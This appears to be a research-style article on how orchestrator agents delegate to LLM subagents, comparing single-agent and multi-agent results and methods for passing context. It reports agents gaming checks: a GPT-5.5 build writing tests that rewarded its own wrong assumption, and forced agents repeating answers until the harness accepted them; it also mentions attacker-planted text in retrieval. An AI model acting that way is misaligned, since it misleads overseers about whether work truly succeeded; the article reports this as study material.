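| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | −50.3% |

The large gain in finance was from 34.9% to 63.1%. A single agent followed one line of research at a time and ran out of steps before it had researched enough of the question, whereas subagents could research different parts at the same time. This fits Anthropic's internal finding that its multi-agent research system beat a single agent.

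Every kind of team did worse than a single agent on PlanCraft. In one example, a single agent crafted a diorite wall in three turns by looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and making the wall. The orchestrator instead had one agent research the recipe and another check the inventory before a third did the crafting. Only the third agent was necessary, because the lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory. The team had the information it needed but used part of its limited budget on coordination.

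In a study later published as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), Kim and colleagues conclude that adding agents tends to reduce accuracy once a single agent solves more than about 45% of a task. This fits some results from *Lost in Delegation*, in which GPT-5 lost the most accuracy and Qwen often gained where it had scored poorly alone. But Qwen also improved from 0.82 to 1.00 on older Nobel questions, where its score alone was already well above 45%. Kim and colleagues' threshold is an average tendency across six benchmarks, and their statistical model explains only 37% of the variation in their results. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, they tested each combination on just 20 tasks.

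They also estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause. They report this as error amplification, which is 17.2 times for independent agents, whose answers a program only combines, and 4.4 times for agents with an orchestrator. These figures don't measure the number of wrong answers. By their more direct measure, teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as single agents.

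Matching the budgets makes the comparison fair but less informative about real products. Each member of a team got fewer steps than the single agent, while a company that adds subagents may be willing to pay for many more tokens. *Lost in Delegation* gave the delegated set-ups a larger search budget, and they still lost accuracy on newer facts, so a lack of resources can't be the only reason teams do worse.

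Other comparisons show that the effect of using several agents depends on the task. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, single agents with the same reasoning budget as teams consistently matched or beat them on questions that require linking several facts, across three model families. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that two coding models working together did worse than one. *Do More Agents Help?* (2026) compares seven set-ups of GPT-4.1 on ten benchmarks and finds gains on some and losses on others.

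*RoboTeam* (2026) found a different pattern with a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, running agents that control groups of robot arms. A single agent and three kinds of team each completed 27 to 29 tasks, but the teams were 2.3 to 2.6 times as fast on the median task. Within six hours, the teams had completed 22 or 23 tasks and the single agent had completed 14. The teams used more tokens because their agents had to read one another's messages. The typical task involved 471 messages in the team with a fixed hierarchy and 184 in a team that created subagents only when it could divide the work.

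Delegation made these agents faster without making them less successful. A better model may be part of the reason. Robot control may also depend less on complete reports than web research does, since a camera can show whether an arm has moved an object to the right place even if the agent controlling the arm doesn't report it.

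## Why do subagents sometimes do better with less context?

Many builders deliberately give their subagents only a small part of the orchestrator's context. Irrelevant text can lower a model's accuracy even when it fits in the context window, and a copied transcript contains the orchestrator's mistakes along with its findings. A subagent may therefore do some tasks better with a short brief than with the full transcript.

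Ruan and colleagues tested how context affects subagents on 50 questions from GAIA, a benchmark of practical research tasks. They kept the subagents' model, tools and system prompt the same and changed only the context field. They report scores of 86% when the field was empty, 84% when it held all of the orchestrator's context, and 96% when it held context the orchestrator had selected.

Those averages don't match the paper's own scores by difficulty level, which work out to 42, 42 and 46 correct answers, or 84%, 84% and 92%. Either way, full context did no better than an instruction alone, and selected context did best. The lead is only four to six questions, so some of it could be luck. Ruan and colleagues' explanation is that subagents without context lacked details from earlier steps, while full context often added irrelevant material.

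### Did separate contexts produce Anthropic's gain?

The best-known result in favour of isolated subagents comes from a research system that Anthropic described in June 2025. A lead agent running Claude Opus 4, with subagents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4, outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2% on an internal test. Anthropic doesn't give the two scores, but if the gain is relative, the multi-agent system scored nearly twice as high even though most of its agents ran on a weaker model.

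One task was to identify every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the task among subagents and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one step at a time, and failed. A subagent looking up one company's board doesn't need to know who sits on another's, so separate contexts did little harm.

The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic reports that a single agent typically uses about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as one agent. On BrowseComp, token use alone explained 80% of the variance in performance, and token use, the number of tool calls and the choice of model together explained 95%. Anthropic concludes that multi-agent systems work "mainly because they help spend enough tokens to solve the problem".

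The 80% and 90.2% figures come from different tests, so we can't conclude that tokens account for 80% of the gain. The 80% figure is also only a correlation. Anthropic doesn't report how a single Opus 4 would have done with four times as many tokens.

Separate contexts may have made the extra token use possible. Each context in Anthropic's system held at most 200,000 tokens. Five subagents can read 100,000 tokens each, or 500,000 in total, whereas a single agent would have to discard or summarise much of that along the way.

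*OrchBench* (2026), which scores plans for dividing up work in a simulation, suggests that this advantage shrinks as context windows grow. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per agent, a single agent scored 0.423 for quality and multi-agent plans averaged 0.725. At 128,000 tokens, the single agent scored 0.852 and the multi-agent plans 0.859, although the multi-agent plans were still much faster. If real agents follow the same pattern, million-token windows remove much of this reason to split a job, unless the job is also larger.

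### Comparisons at equal budgets

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* gave single agents and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before it answers. With a limit of 1,000, single agents averaged 41.8%, and the best kind of team, in which agents debated their answers, averaged 38.8%. At 10,000, single agents averaged 42.6% and the best team 42.3%. Teams did better only at the smallest limit, 100 tokens, which left too little room for useful reasoning.

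In the design closest to ordinary delegation, a planner divides the question into steps and each worker passes a message to the next. This design scored 38.9% with 2,000 tokens and 38.7% with 10,000, so more thinking didn't make up for whatever it lost by dividing the work.

The data-processing inequality favours the single agent only if that agent makes full use of its context. The paper therefore predicts that a team can outperform a single agent that uses its context badly enough.

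To test this, the researchers damaged the input to Qwen3-30B. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team, but at 70% the team was clearly better. When they instead added irrelevant sentences on a similar topic, the single agent stayed ahead by a smaller margin. An agent's transcript is more like this last case, because it is full of related but unneeded text, so the experiment gives only limited support for splitting the work in practice. The experiment also used no tools, and reading large amounts of material with tools is one of the main jobs people give subagents.

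*Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents* (2026) tested agents that operate a computer. Splitting the work into two stages was less accurate and used more tokens than using a single agent.

*Same Context, Different Agents* (Sourati, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that a team can gain from something other than a larger budget. It tested seven models on 1,514 tasks that required evidence from files, databases, documents or the web. In the orchestrated version, a planner without tools delegated to specialists with separate contexts, and a verifier checked what they returned.

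GPT-5.5 gained 35 points from orchestration. On its own, it answered 54% of the tasks without using any tool, although it was instructed to compute answers from the data. To test whether the gain came from the budget, the researchers had the harness reject a single agent's answers until the agent had used a tool at least once, or until it had also made as many model calls as the orchestrated version.

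| Benchmark | Single GPT-5.5 agent | Forced to use a tool | Forced to match the number of calls | Orchestrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KramaBench | 22% | 40% | 38% | 73% |
| HybridDeepResearch | 8% | 22% | 25% | 53% |
| FDABench, multiple choice | 3% | 6% | 6% | 40% |

The forced agents typically took one action, then used their extra calls to repeat the same answer until the harness accepted it, rather than to investigate further. They cost 33% to 62% as much as the orchestrated version. Orchestration helped because the planner asked for specific evidence and the specialists had to return it. The experiment doesn't show whether this required separate contexts, since no single agent worked through the same requests in one context.

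Orchestration made the strongest models worse. Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which nearly always inspected the data without being made to, scored an average of 5 points lower and cost 1.7 times as much. Orchestration lowered accuracy in 13 of the 17 combinations of model and benchmark where a single agent scored above 45%, and raised it in 17 of the 18 where a single agent scored 45% or less. This closely matches the threshold Kim and colleagues found with older models.

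Much of Anthropic's gain therefore probably came from the agents reading more, and some of it from a structure that made them do so. Separate contexts helped by making room for the extra text, but these comparisons provide little evidence that isolation alone makes a capable model more accurate.

### Reviewing code without the coder's context

The case for isolation is stronger when one agent checks another's work. Cognition's Devin Review examines pull requests written by Devin. Yan reports that it finds an average of two bugs per pull request, about 58% of them severe, such as logic errors and security vulnerabilities. Cognition found that the review works best when the two agents share no context beforehand.

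One reason Yan gives is that the reviewer's input is shorter. After hours of work, the coder's context is full of files, command output and abandoned approaches, and the coder can fail to use important details when its context is that long. The reviewer starts with only the changed lines and looks up whatever else it needs.

The other reason is that the reviewer doesn't start from the coder's assumptions. Without the specification, it has to work out what the code does by reading it, so it can question choices that the coder took for granted. Some of those choices may come from the user. If a user asks for an insecure way of storing passwords, a coder that follows the request may never flag the problem, but a reviewer that hasn't seen the request is more likely to report a vulnerability.

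These two explanations lead to different predictions. If length is the problem, a model that handles long inputs well could review just as effectively with the coder's full transcript. If assumptions are the problem, even a two-sentence summary of the coder's conclusions could make the review worse. Yan doesn't separate the two, and he gives no bug counts for a reviewer that did share context.

Sourati and colleagues provide some support for the second reason. In another part of their study, they gave agents an accurate description of the available data and told them to verify every entry. The strongest models checked less as a result. Opus 5.5 stopped using tools in 73 runs where it had used them before, and started using them in only 11 where it had not. In the runs where the strongest models stopped looking at the data, their accuracy fell from 68% to 31%.

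The description itself was rarely wrong. Sourati and colleagues examined 100 answers from these models that went from right to wrong. The description had misled the agent in 2 cases, and the agent had stopped checking in 25. Average accuracy for these models fell by only 0.4 points, so the harm was limited to a minority of runs. A reviewer that reads "the retry logic is tested and works" might likewise skip checking the retry logic, even if the statement is true.

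Yan argues that the same model can both write and review code because agents have no ego to protect and their behaviour depends on their context, so a fresh context removes much of the bias one would expect from a person checking their own work. Yan acknowledges that training can still leave both agents with the same blind spots, which could lead the reviewer to repeat the coder's mistakes, but assumes that training is now good enough for this not to matter much.

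### Why the coder has to filter the findings

A reviewer without the user's instructions can't tell a mistake from a choice the user made. Suppose the user asked for a function to return an empty list when it finds no records. The reviewer may report this as a hidden error. The coder's context includes the user's request, so the coder can reject the finding. If it accepts the finding, it will undo something the user asked for.

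Yan warns that without this filtering, the agents can disobey the user, do work nobody asked for or keep passing the code back and forth. Devin Review often goes through several rounds and finds new bugs in each, so the coder also has to judge when to stop. Yan says current models can make reasonable decisions about this with some dedicated prompting.

The coder can also filter out too much. If it rejects every finding that conflicts with an instruction, it will reject the warning about insecure passwords too, and lose the benefit of an independent review. In that case, it would be better for the coder to tell the user about the conflict.

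Cognition's "smart friend", described in the same article, gets the coder's full context. The difference makes sense because an adviser asked what to do next needs to know what the coder has already tried, whereas a reviewer can find many bugs from the code alone.

### Protecting the orchestrator's context

Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that subagents are valuable mainly because they keep text out of the orchestrator's context. Garg, an engineer at the software consultancy Thoughtworks, ran four Claude Code subagents on one codebase. Three of them finished in about 12, 7 and 5.5 minutes, so running them in parallel saved roughly half the time.

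While the subagents worked, the orchestrator suggested checking on them, and Garg agreed. The tool it used copied a subagent's entire raw transcript, tens of thousands of tokens long, into the orchestrator's context. A second check did the same. Garg points out that this text remained in the context for every later turn, where it competed with the design decisions and constraints that only the orchestrator had. He describes the token bill as a one-time cost, but the text also adds to the bill for every later call.

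Two of the subagents also worked on the same part of the program, and each had to learn its architecture and testing conventions separately. Garg concludes that tasks requiring the same understanding of the code should usually stay with one agent, a principle he calls "cognitive locality". His rules for later sessions include preferring two to four subagents at a time, not fetching a full transcript to answer a simple question, and merging tasks that involve the same files.

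This account rests mainly on one incident. Garg had no token counts for individual calls, and the claim that the status checks used more tokens than the duplicated work came from the orchestrator's own review of the session. He describes his view of what subagents are for as a belief rather than something he measured.

Garg's argument is about limiting what subagents return, so it also doesn't require them to start with little context. A fork can begin with the orchestrator's whole transcript and still return only a short report, which protects the orchestrator just as well. Limiting the report has drawbacks too, since subagents may leave out doubts and blocked pages.

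### Which work suits isolation?

Isolation works well for tasks whose correct result doesn't depend on what the orchestrator and the other subagents know. Examples include looking up a company's board members and searching a codebase for every use of a function. Finding bugs in finished code mostly qualifies, but deciding which bugs to fix doesn't.

Kim and colleagues show how much the task matters. In their most isolated teams, agents had no orchestrator and never exchanged messages, and a final step combined their answers. These teams scored about 57% higher than a single agent with the same computing budget on financial analysis, where agents could study different aspects of a company separately. They scored 70% lower than the single agent on planning in Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before.

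On web research, the isolated teams scored 35% lower than a single agent, while teams whose members could exchange messages scored 9.2% higher. Even independent searches may need some coordination. A search also needs an accurate brief, as GPT-5's search for a song instead of a novel showed.

Sourati and colleagues found a similar boundary with newer models. Orchestration did not lower the strongest models' scores on tasks that stayed within files or a single database, but it lowered them by 6 to 12 points on tasks that linked a database with documents and web searches, where a clue from one source can determine what to look for in the next. With orchestration, these models also stated the assumptions behind an answer to an ambiguous question in only 8% of runs, down from 23%.

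Linked edits need shared context because each edit depends on choices made in the others, which is why Cognition lets only one agent write. Any task that depends on an earlier decision by the user, such as writing tests for the function that returns an empty list, also needs shared context.

Some context is worth including even when a subagent otherwise does better in isolation. None of these studies suggests that a subagent works better without a warning such as the one about the customer database. The warning is about 15 tokens long and doesn't bias a search or a review, so leaving it out gains almost nothing. A reviewer that can run commands still needs to know which database it mustn't touch before Friday, even if it doesn't need the coder's reasoning.

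## Which methods reduce the loss without copying everything?

An orchestrator can give a subagent more than a short brief without copying its whole transcript. It can attach files or notes, return to a subagent that has already worked on the problem, or let the subagent look things up. Developers can also train models to write better briefs and reports, or pass a model's internal state in place of text.

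### One subtask, three handoffs

Suppose a user is building a tool that checks uploaded contracts, and the orchestrator asks a subagent to write the function that opens a contract and records any violations. The orchestrator's context contains the upload specification, which puts each document in a field called `file_data`. It also contains the user's request that the function return an empty list when it finds no violations, a warning not to touch the customer database before Friday, and a test result showing that one PDF library can't read scanned pages. Nobody has mentioned how large the files can be.

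An orchestrator might give a subagent only the instruction "write a function that opens an uploaded contract and records any violations". It could also include the path to the specification file. In a third version, it adds a tool for searching the orchestrator's transcript.

| Detail | Bare brief | Brief and file | Brief, file and transcript search |
|---|---|---|---|
| The field name `file_data` | Missing | Exact, once the subagent opens the file | Exact, once the subagent opens the file |
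| Return an empty list | Missing | Missing | Available if it searches for what to return |
| The library can't read scanned pages | Missing | Missing | Available if it searches for the library |
| No database changes before Friday | Missing | Missing | Available if it searches for the database |
| Maximum file size | Missing | Missing | Missing, though a search can show that nobody settled it |

The subagent may well search for the return value, because it can't finish the function without choosing one. It has less reason to search for rules about the database, since recording a violation looks like an ordinary step. Adding a sentence about those rules to the brief would be more reliable than leaving the subagent to search for them, but the orchestrator would have to recognise that the subtask involves the database.

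### Files and references

Sending a file's path preserves material that already exists in an exact form, such as a specification, a table of results or a piece of code, because the subagent opens the original. Each handoff only has to preserve the path, which is much shorter than the file.

References also help when subagents return results. Anthropic recommends that subagents store finished work outside the conversation and return a short reference to it, so that the lead agent doesn't have to retell the work in a "game of telephone". It says this suits code, reports and charts particularly well. At the end of a job in Anthropic's research system, a separate agent receives the source documents with the finished report and finds the exact passage to cite for each claim. Anthropic gives no figures for how much either practice improves accuracy.

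Srivastava and colleagues plan to prevent the loss of field names by giving the coding subagent the interface specification as a file, as the native harnesses already do. They expect this to remove the part of the handoff loss they could measure, but have not yet reported a test. The benefit will probably be limited, because lost field names caused only 29 of the 54 interface failures in their audit, and most of the others involved details the orchestrator never had.

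A subagent also needs the tools to act on what it reads. In a banking task from the same benchmark, Opus 4.8 built an agent with a written policy for handling card disputes, but left out two of the software tools the agent needed to follow it. In one case, the agent checked a customer's identity and identified the type of dispute, then transferred the customer without filing anything. It handled 6 of 97 cases correctly in the trial the researchers reviewed.

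Exact data can also keep parallel subagents consistent. Ding and colleagues wrote model plans for the tasks in their benchmark, including a survey of five research papers. In that plan, five subagents each read one paper and return a short record with the paper's exact identifier, the source of each fact and a note of anything missing or contradictory. The orchestrator checks the records and combines them into a fixed dataset. Two more subagents then use it to build a spreadsheet and a slide deck without recalculating anything, so the two files should agree.

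They tested such plans by giving them to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Judging by their normalised scores, the model solved about as many tasks as a single agent did, in 13% fewer critical steps (their measure of speed) but at 3.2 times the cost. The plans also specify when to delegate and to whom, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of passing on exact data. It does suggest that careful handoffs can make a team as accurate as a single agent, though not more accurate.

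### Notes attached to every subagent

Much of what an orchestrator learns isn't in any specification. This includes which approaches failed, which conventions the team has settled on and facts that took a long search to find. Written notes can pass this on to later subagents.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* describes the most developed system of this kind. From February to June 2026, a team of agents translated a theorem from quantum physics, and much of the theory behind it, into proofs for Lean, a program that checks mathematical arguments. Subagents couldn't see the orchestrator's conversation, so the orchestrator attached selected notes to their starting context as read-only background.

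The orchestrator most often used the notes to pass on what a search had found. A cheap model searched Mathlib, Lean's library of existing proofs, for results that might help, and wrote a memo with their exact statements. The orchestrator reviewed the memo and, if the approach looked feasible, attached it to the context of a more expensive model that wrote the proof. The orchestrator didn't have to paraphrase the memo, and the second model didn't have to repeat the search. The researchers say that finding the right existing result was often the step that saved the most effort.

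The project accumulated about 450 notes, including about 60 plans and search memos and 15 records of errors and counterexamples. The team could pin up to ten notes, and every agent had instructions to read the pinned notes at the start of a session. With pinning, the orchestrator doesn't have to choose notes for each subagent. For example, a pinned note about the customer database would reach the subagent that opens contracts even if the orchestrator saw no connection between the two. Someone would still have to write the note and remove it once it no longer applied.

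The agents proved every step of the main theorem, but the project is a demonstration, so it can't show how they would have done without the notes. Anthropic reports measuring something similar. It had an agent try a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description to prevent the mistakes it had made. Later agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. This is good evidence that a tested note can save work, though Anthropic doesn't say whether the agents' answers also became more accurate.

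Notes can also become outdated. The physicists' agents kept a readable account of the whole proof, called the blueprint, but its text came to differ from the Lean code as the agents made edits. The team then had a program confirm that every link from the blueprint led to a real piece of code, and a reviewing model judge whether the text and the code meant the same thing.

A mistaken assumption is more dangerous when many agents build on it. Early in the project, the agents adopted a condition that made the theorem easier to prove but restricted it to a small class of cases. Lean accepted the proofs because they were correct for the narrower theorem, and many later results depended on them. The human supervisor caught the problem by reading the blueprint. Six rounds of such reviews each found 10 to 30 issues, so this system of shared notes still depended on a person who knew the intended theorem.

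### Resuming a subagent

The harness can keep a finished subagent's transcript and later add a new message to it, so the subagent continues with everything it has read still in its context. The main agents in Ding and colleagues' harness are told to prefer this when a subagent already has relevant context, or when a new task continues its earlier work.

Resuming a subagent mainly helps recover what it found but didn't report. The subagent that returned "2026" as the year a lamp went on sale still has the two conflicting shop pages in its context. If the orchestrator asks how it chose the year, the subagent can describe the conflict, whereas a new subagent would have to repeat the search, as GPT-5's did in *Lost in Delegation*.

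Resuming a subagent can also save money. If a subagent on Opus 5.5 has a transcript of 50,000 tokens, reading it from the cache for a follow-up call costs about one cent. If the cache has expired, storing the transcript again costs 25 cents. Storing the same material for a new subagent would also cost 25 cents, plus the cost of finding it.

Every version of the harness that Ding and colleagues compared includes the rule about resuming, so their results don't show how much the rule helps. A resumed subagent has the context of its own earlier task, not the orchestrator's, and the orchestrator has to tell it about anything that has changed since. Its transcript may also contain old versions of files, or a wrong conclusion that the subagent keeps relying on. A new subagent is better for a second opinion.

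### Questions and searches

If a subagent can ask questions, the orchestrator doesn't have to predict everything the subagent will need, which is the main difficulty of writing a summary in advance. Reading a cached 150,000-token conversation to answer one question costs about three cents on Opus 5.5. But the subagent has to wait for the reply, which is still a paraphrase unless the orchestrator quotes the original.

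A subagent that searches the transcript directly gets the original words. A recursive language model extends this idea. The harness stores a long text outside the model's context, as data in a programming environment. The model writes code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and can start further model calls on the pieces that look relevant. If the long text is the orchestrator's transcript, the subagent can use any part of it without reading all 150,000 tokens. Keeping its context short should also reduce long-context degradation.

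The result depends on the type of search. A search for exact words will find the warning about `customers_eu` only if the subagent uses that name or another word from the message. A search by meaning can find it without a shared word, but can also return a passage that is merely similar. An O'Reilly article warns that such a search can also return a decision the user has since reversed, or text that an attacker has planted. It recommends filtering by date and by job, and excluding entries that newer ones have replaced. The article promotes a database product, MongoDB, and does not test these filters, but the risk of returning a reversed decision is real for any transcript in which a user changes their mind.

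*AppSci-Bench* offers some evidence about how well models ask questions, because its simulated customer reveals details only when asked. The people who tried its tasks obtained more of the requirements than any model. The models tended to ask their questions before building, while the people kept returning to the customer as they worked, typically for more than 20 turns. Many needs become clear only during the work, so a subagent that can ask questions only at the start would miss much of the benefit of asking.

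Asking more often doesn't by itself obtain more of the requirements. Two people each obtained 92% of them for the invoice-checking task, one in 26 turns and the other in 5. Obtaining more requirements doesn't guarantee a better product either. Across all the models, builds tended to score higher when the model had obtained more requirements (correlation 0.34). Among models of similar ability, the correlation was 0.29 for the strongest group but slightly negative for the other two. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that most of the overall link arises because stronger models both ask better questions and build better agents. The models in their test question a customer rather than an orchestrator, but a subagent would need much the same skill.

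### Noticing that something is missing

A subagent has to notice that information is missing before it can ask for it, search for it or open the right file. In the failed contract checker, the subagent's code tried three likely field names in turn. This suggests that the brief had not specified the name, yet the subagent guessed instead of trying to find out.

Errors can reveal gaps in an agent's context. A banking agent built by Claude Haiku 4.5 expected a field called `message`, while the benchmark sent one called `messages`. A check before scoring returned an error that the `message` field was missing. An agent that gets this error while it is still building can ask about that specific field. The contract checker had no such protection and continued without the document. Stopping with an error would have been safer.

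Tests help less when the same agent writes both the tests and the code. In another banking build, GPT-5.5 assumed that its agent couldn't look up customers by email or name, although it had tools for both. One of its five test cases rewarded the agent for asking the customer for an ID number instead. The build's score on its own tests rose from 0.785 to a perfect 1.0, but the finished agent handled only 5 of 97 cases correctly in the benchmark's trial. The mistaken assumption doesn't explain every failure, but the tests couldn't have exposed it. An orchestrator that has the specification is better placed to write the tests, or at least some of the cases.

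Suppose a subagent changes the customer database on Wednesday because it doesn't know to wait until Friday. Ordinary tests won't catch the mistake because the code works, and nothing in the subagent's context suggests that it should ask first. Subagents therefore need to be given prohibitions like this without having to ask, either in the brief or in a pinned note. The harness can also withhold permission to change the database until Friday, which works even if every agent has lost the warning.

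### Training models to delegate and report

Training could help agents choose what to include and recognize what is missing. A developer can train a model to imitate successful delegations, as in *SearchSwarm*, or use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. The same methods can teach a subagent to report doubts and blocked pages.

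*SearchSwarm* provides the best, though imperfect, evidence that such training improves results. Ding and colleagues found that current models differ widely in how much they benefit from subagents. On the tasks where Kimi K3 used subagents, their scores imply that it succeeded about 29% more often than it did alone, while GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 26% less often. Kimi K3 was also selective, using no subagents in half of the tasks marked as needing them. The researchers don't attribute these differences to training. Kimi K3 may also have benefited from a harness based on its own developer's coding tool, though its single-agent runs used the same harness.

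Delegation skills may not transfer fully from one harness to another. Srivastava and colleagues note that developers tune their models to the tools and prompts of their own harnesses, and report that models sometimes struggled with the tool-use rules in the researchers' harness. A model that has learned to write good briefs in one product might do less well in another that divides the work differently.

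Orchestrators also need training in judging what subagents return. Ding and colleagues examined tasks that a model solved alone but failed when it had subagents available. In more than half of them, a subagent's failure had carried over into the final result. An orchestrator trained to check subagents' reports might have caught some of these failures.

Training that selects only for correct answers, as *SearchSwarm*'s did, does little to teach a model to pass restrictions on to its subagents. A better training task might include a database that records every change, and lower the score if any subagent changes the database too early. Even then, it would be hard to tell which of several agents had left out the restriction, because one score covers the whole run.

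### Passing internal states instead of text

Agents can also exchange some of a model's internal calculations. For each token, every layer of a typical language model computes two lists of numbers, called a key and a value. If *x*ᵢ is the layer's current representation of token *i*, then

*k*ᵢ = *K* *x*ᵢ and *v*ᵢ = *V* *x*ᵢ

where *K* and *V* are tables of numbers fixed by training. When the model processes a later token, it computes a query *q* from that token in a similar way. The attention score for token *i* is *q* · *k*ᵢ, divided by the square root of the key's length. The values hold the information that the model mixes according to those scores. The stored keys and values for all tokens and layers are called the key-value cache. A subagent that loads the orchestrator's cache can continue from that point without processing the text again.

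Loading the full key-value cache into the same model saves computation, as prompt caching already does for forks, but it gives the subagent no more information than reading the same text would. The exception is when the harness has removed earlier reasoning from the text. The keys and values of later tokens depend partly on that reasoning and can carry traces of it, so passing them on might preserve some of what a copy of the remaining text would lose.

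O'Reilly describes a related system, OneFlow, in which a single model plays every agent in a team and reuses one cache. It reportedly matched the results of teams whose agents all run on the same model, with less overhead. OneFlow saves work by giving up separate contexts, so it doesn't show that a cache is a good way to pass information between agents that stay separate.

A harness could avoid copying everything by sending a subagent only the relevant part of a cache, but this is harder than sending the whole cache. The stored numbers for the user's warning depend on its position in the conversation and on everything before it. If the harness moves them into a subagent's much shorter context, they no longer match their position or the text before them, and the model may have to recompute some of them.

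The two models also have to be compatible. Different models have different tables *K* and *V*, and often different numbers of layers, so one model can't use another's keys directly. Researchers have trained small networks to translate between the caches of particular models, but each new pairing may need its own translator.

Caches are also very large. For each token, Llama 3.1 8B stores 8 keys and 8 values in each of its 32 layers, and each key or value contains 128 numbers. At two bytes per number, that comes to about 131,000 bytes per token, or 13 gigabytes for 100,000 tokens. The text itself takes up around 400 kilobytes.

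The most serious drawback for users is that people can't read a cache. Srivastava and colleagues found the lost field name by searching the orchestrator's briefs for `file_data`, and a user can check a subagent's transcript for the warning about Friday. Neither check is possible if the agents exchange only keys and values. The orchestrator could also write a readable brief, but the user couldn't easily tell whether it conveyed the same information as the cache.
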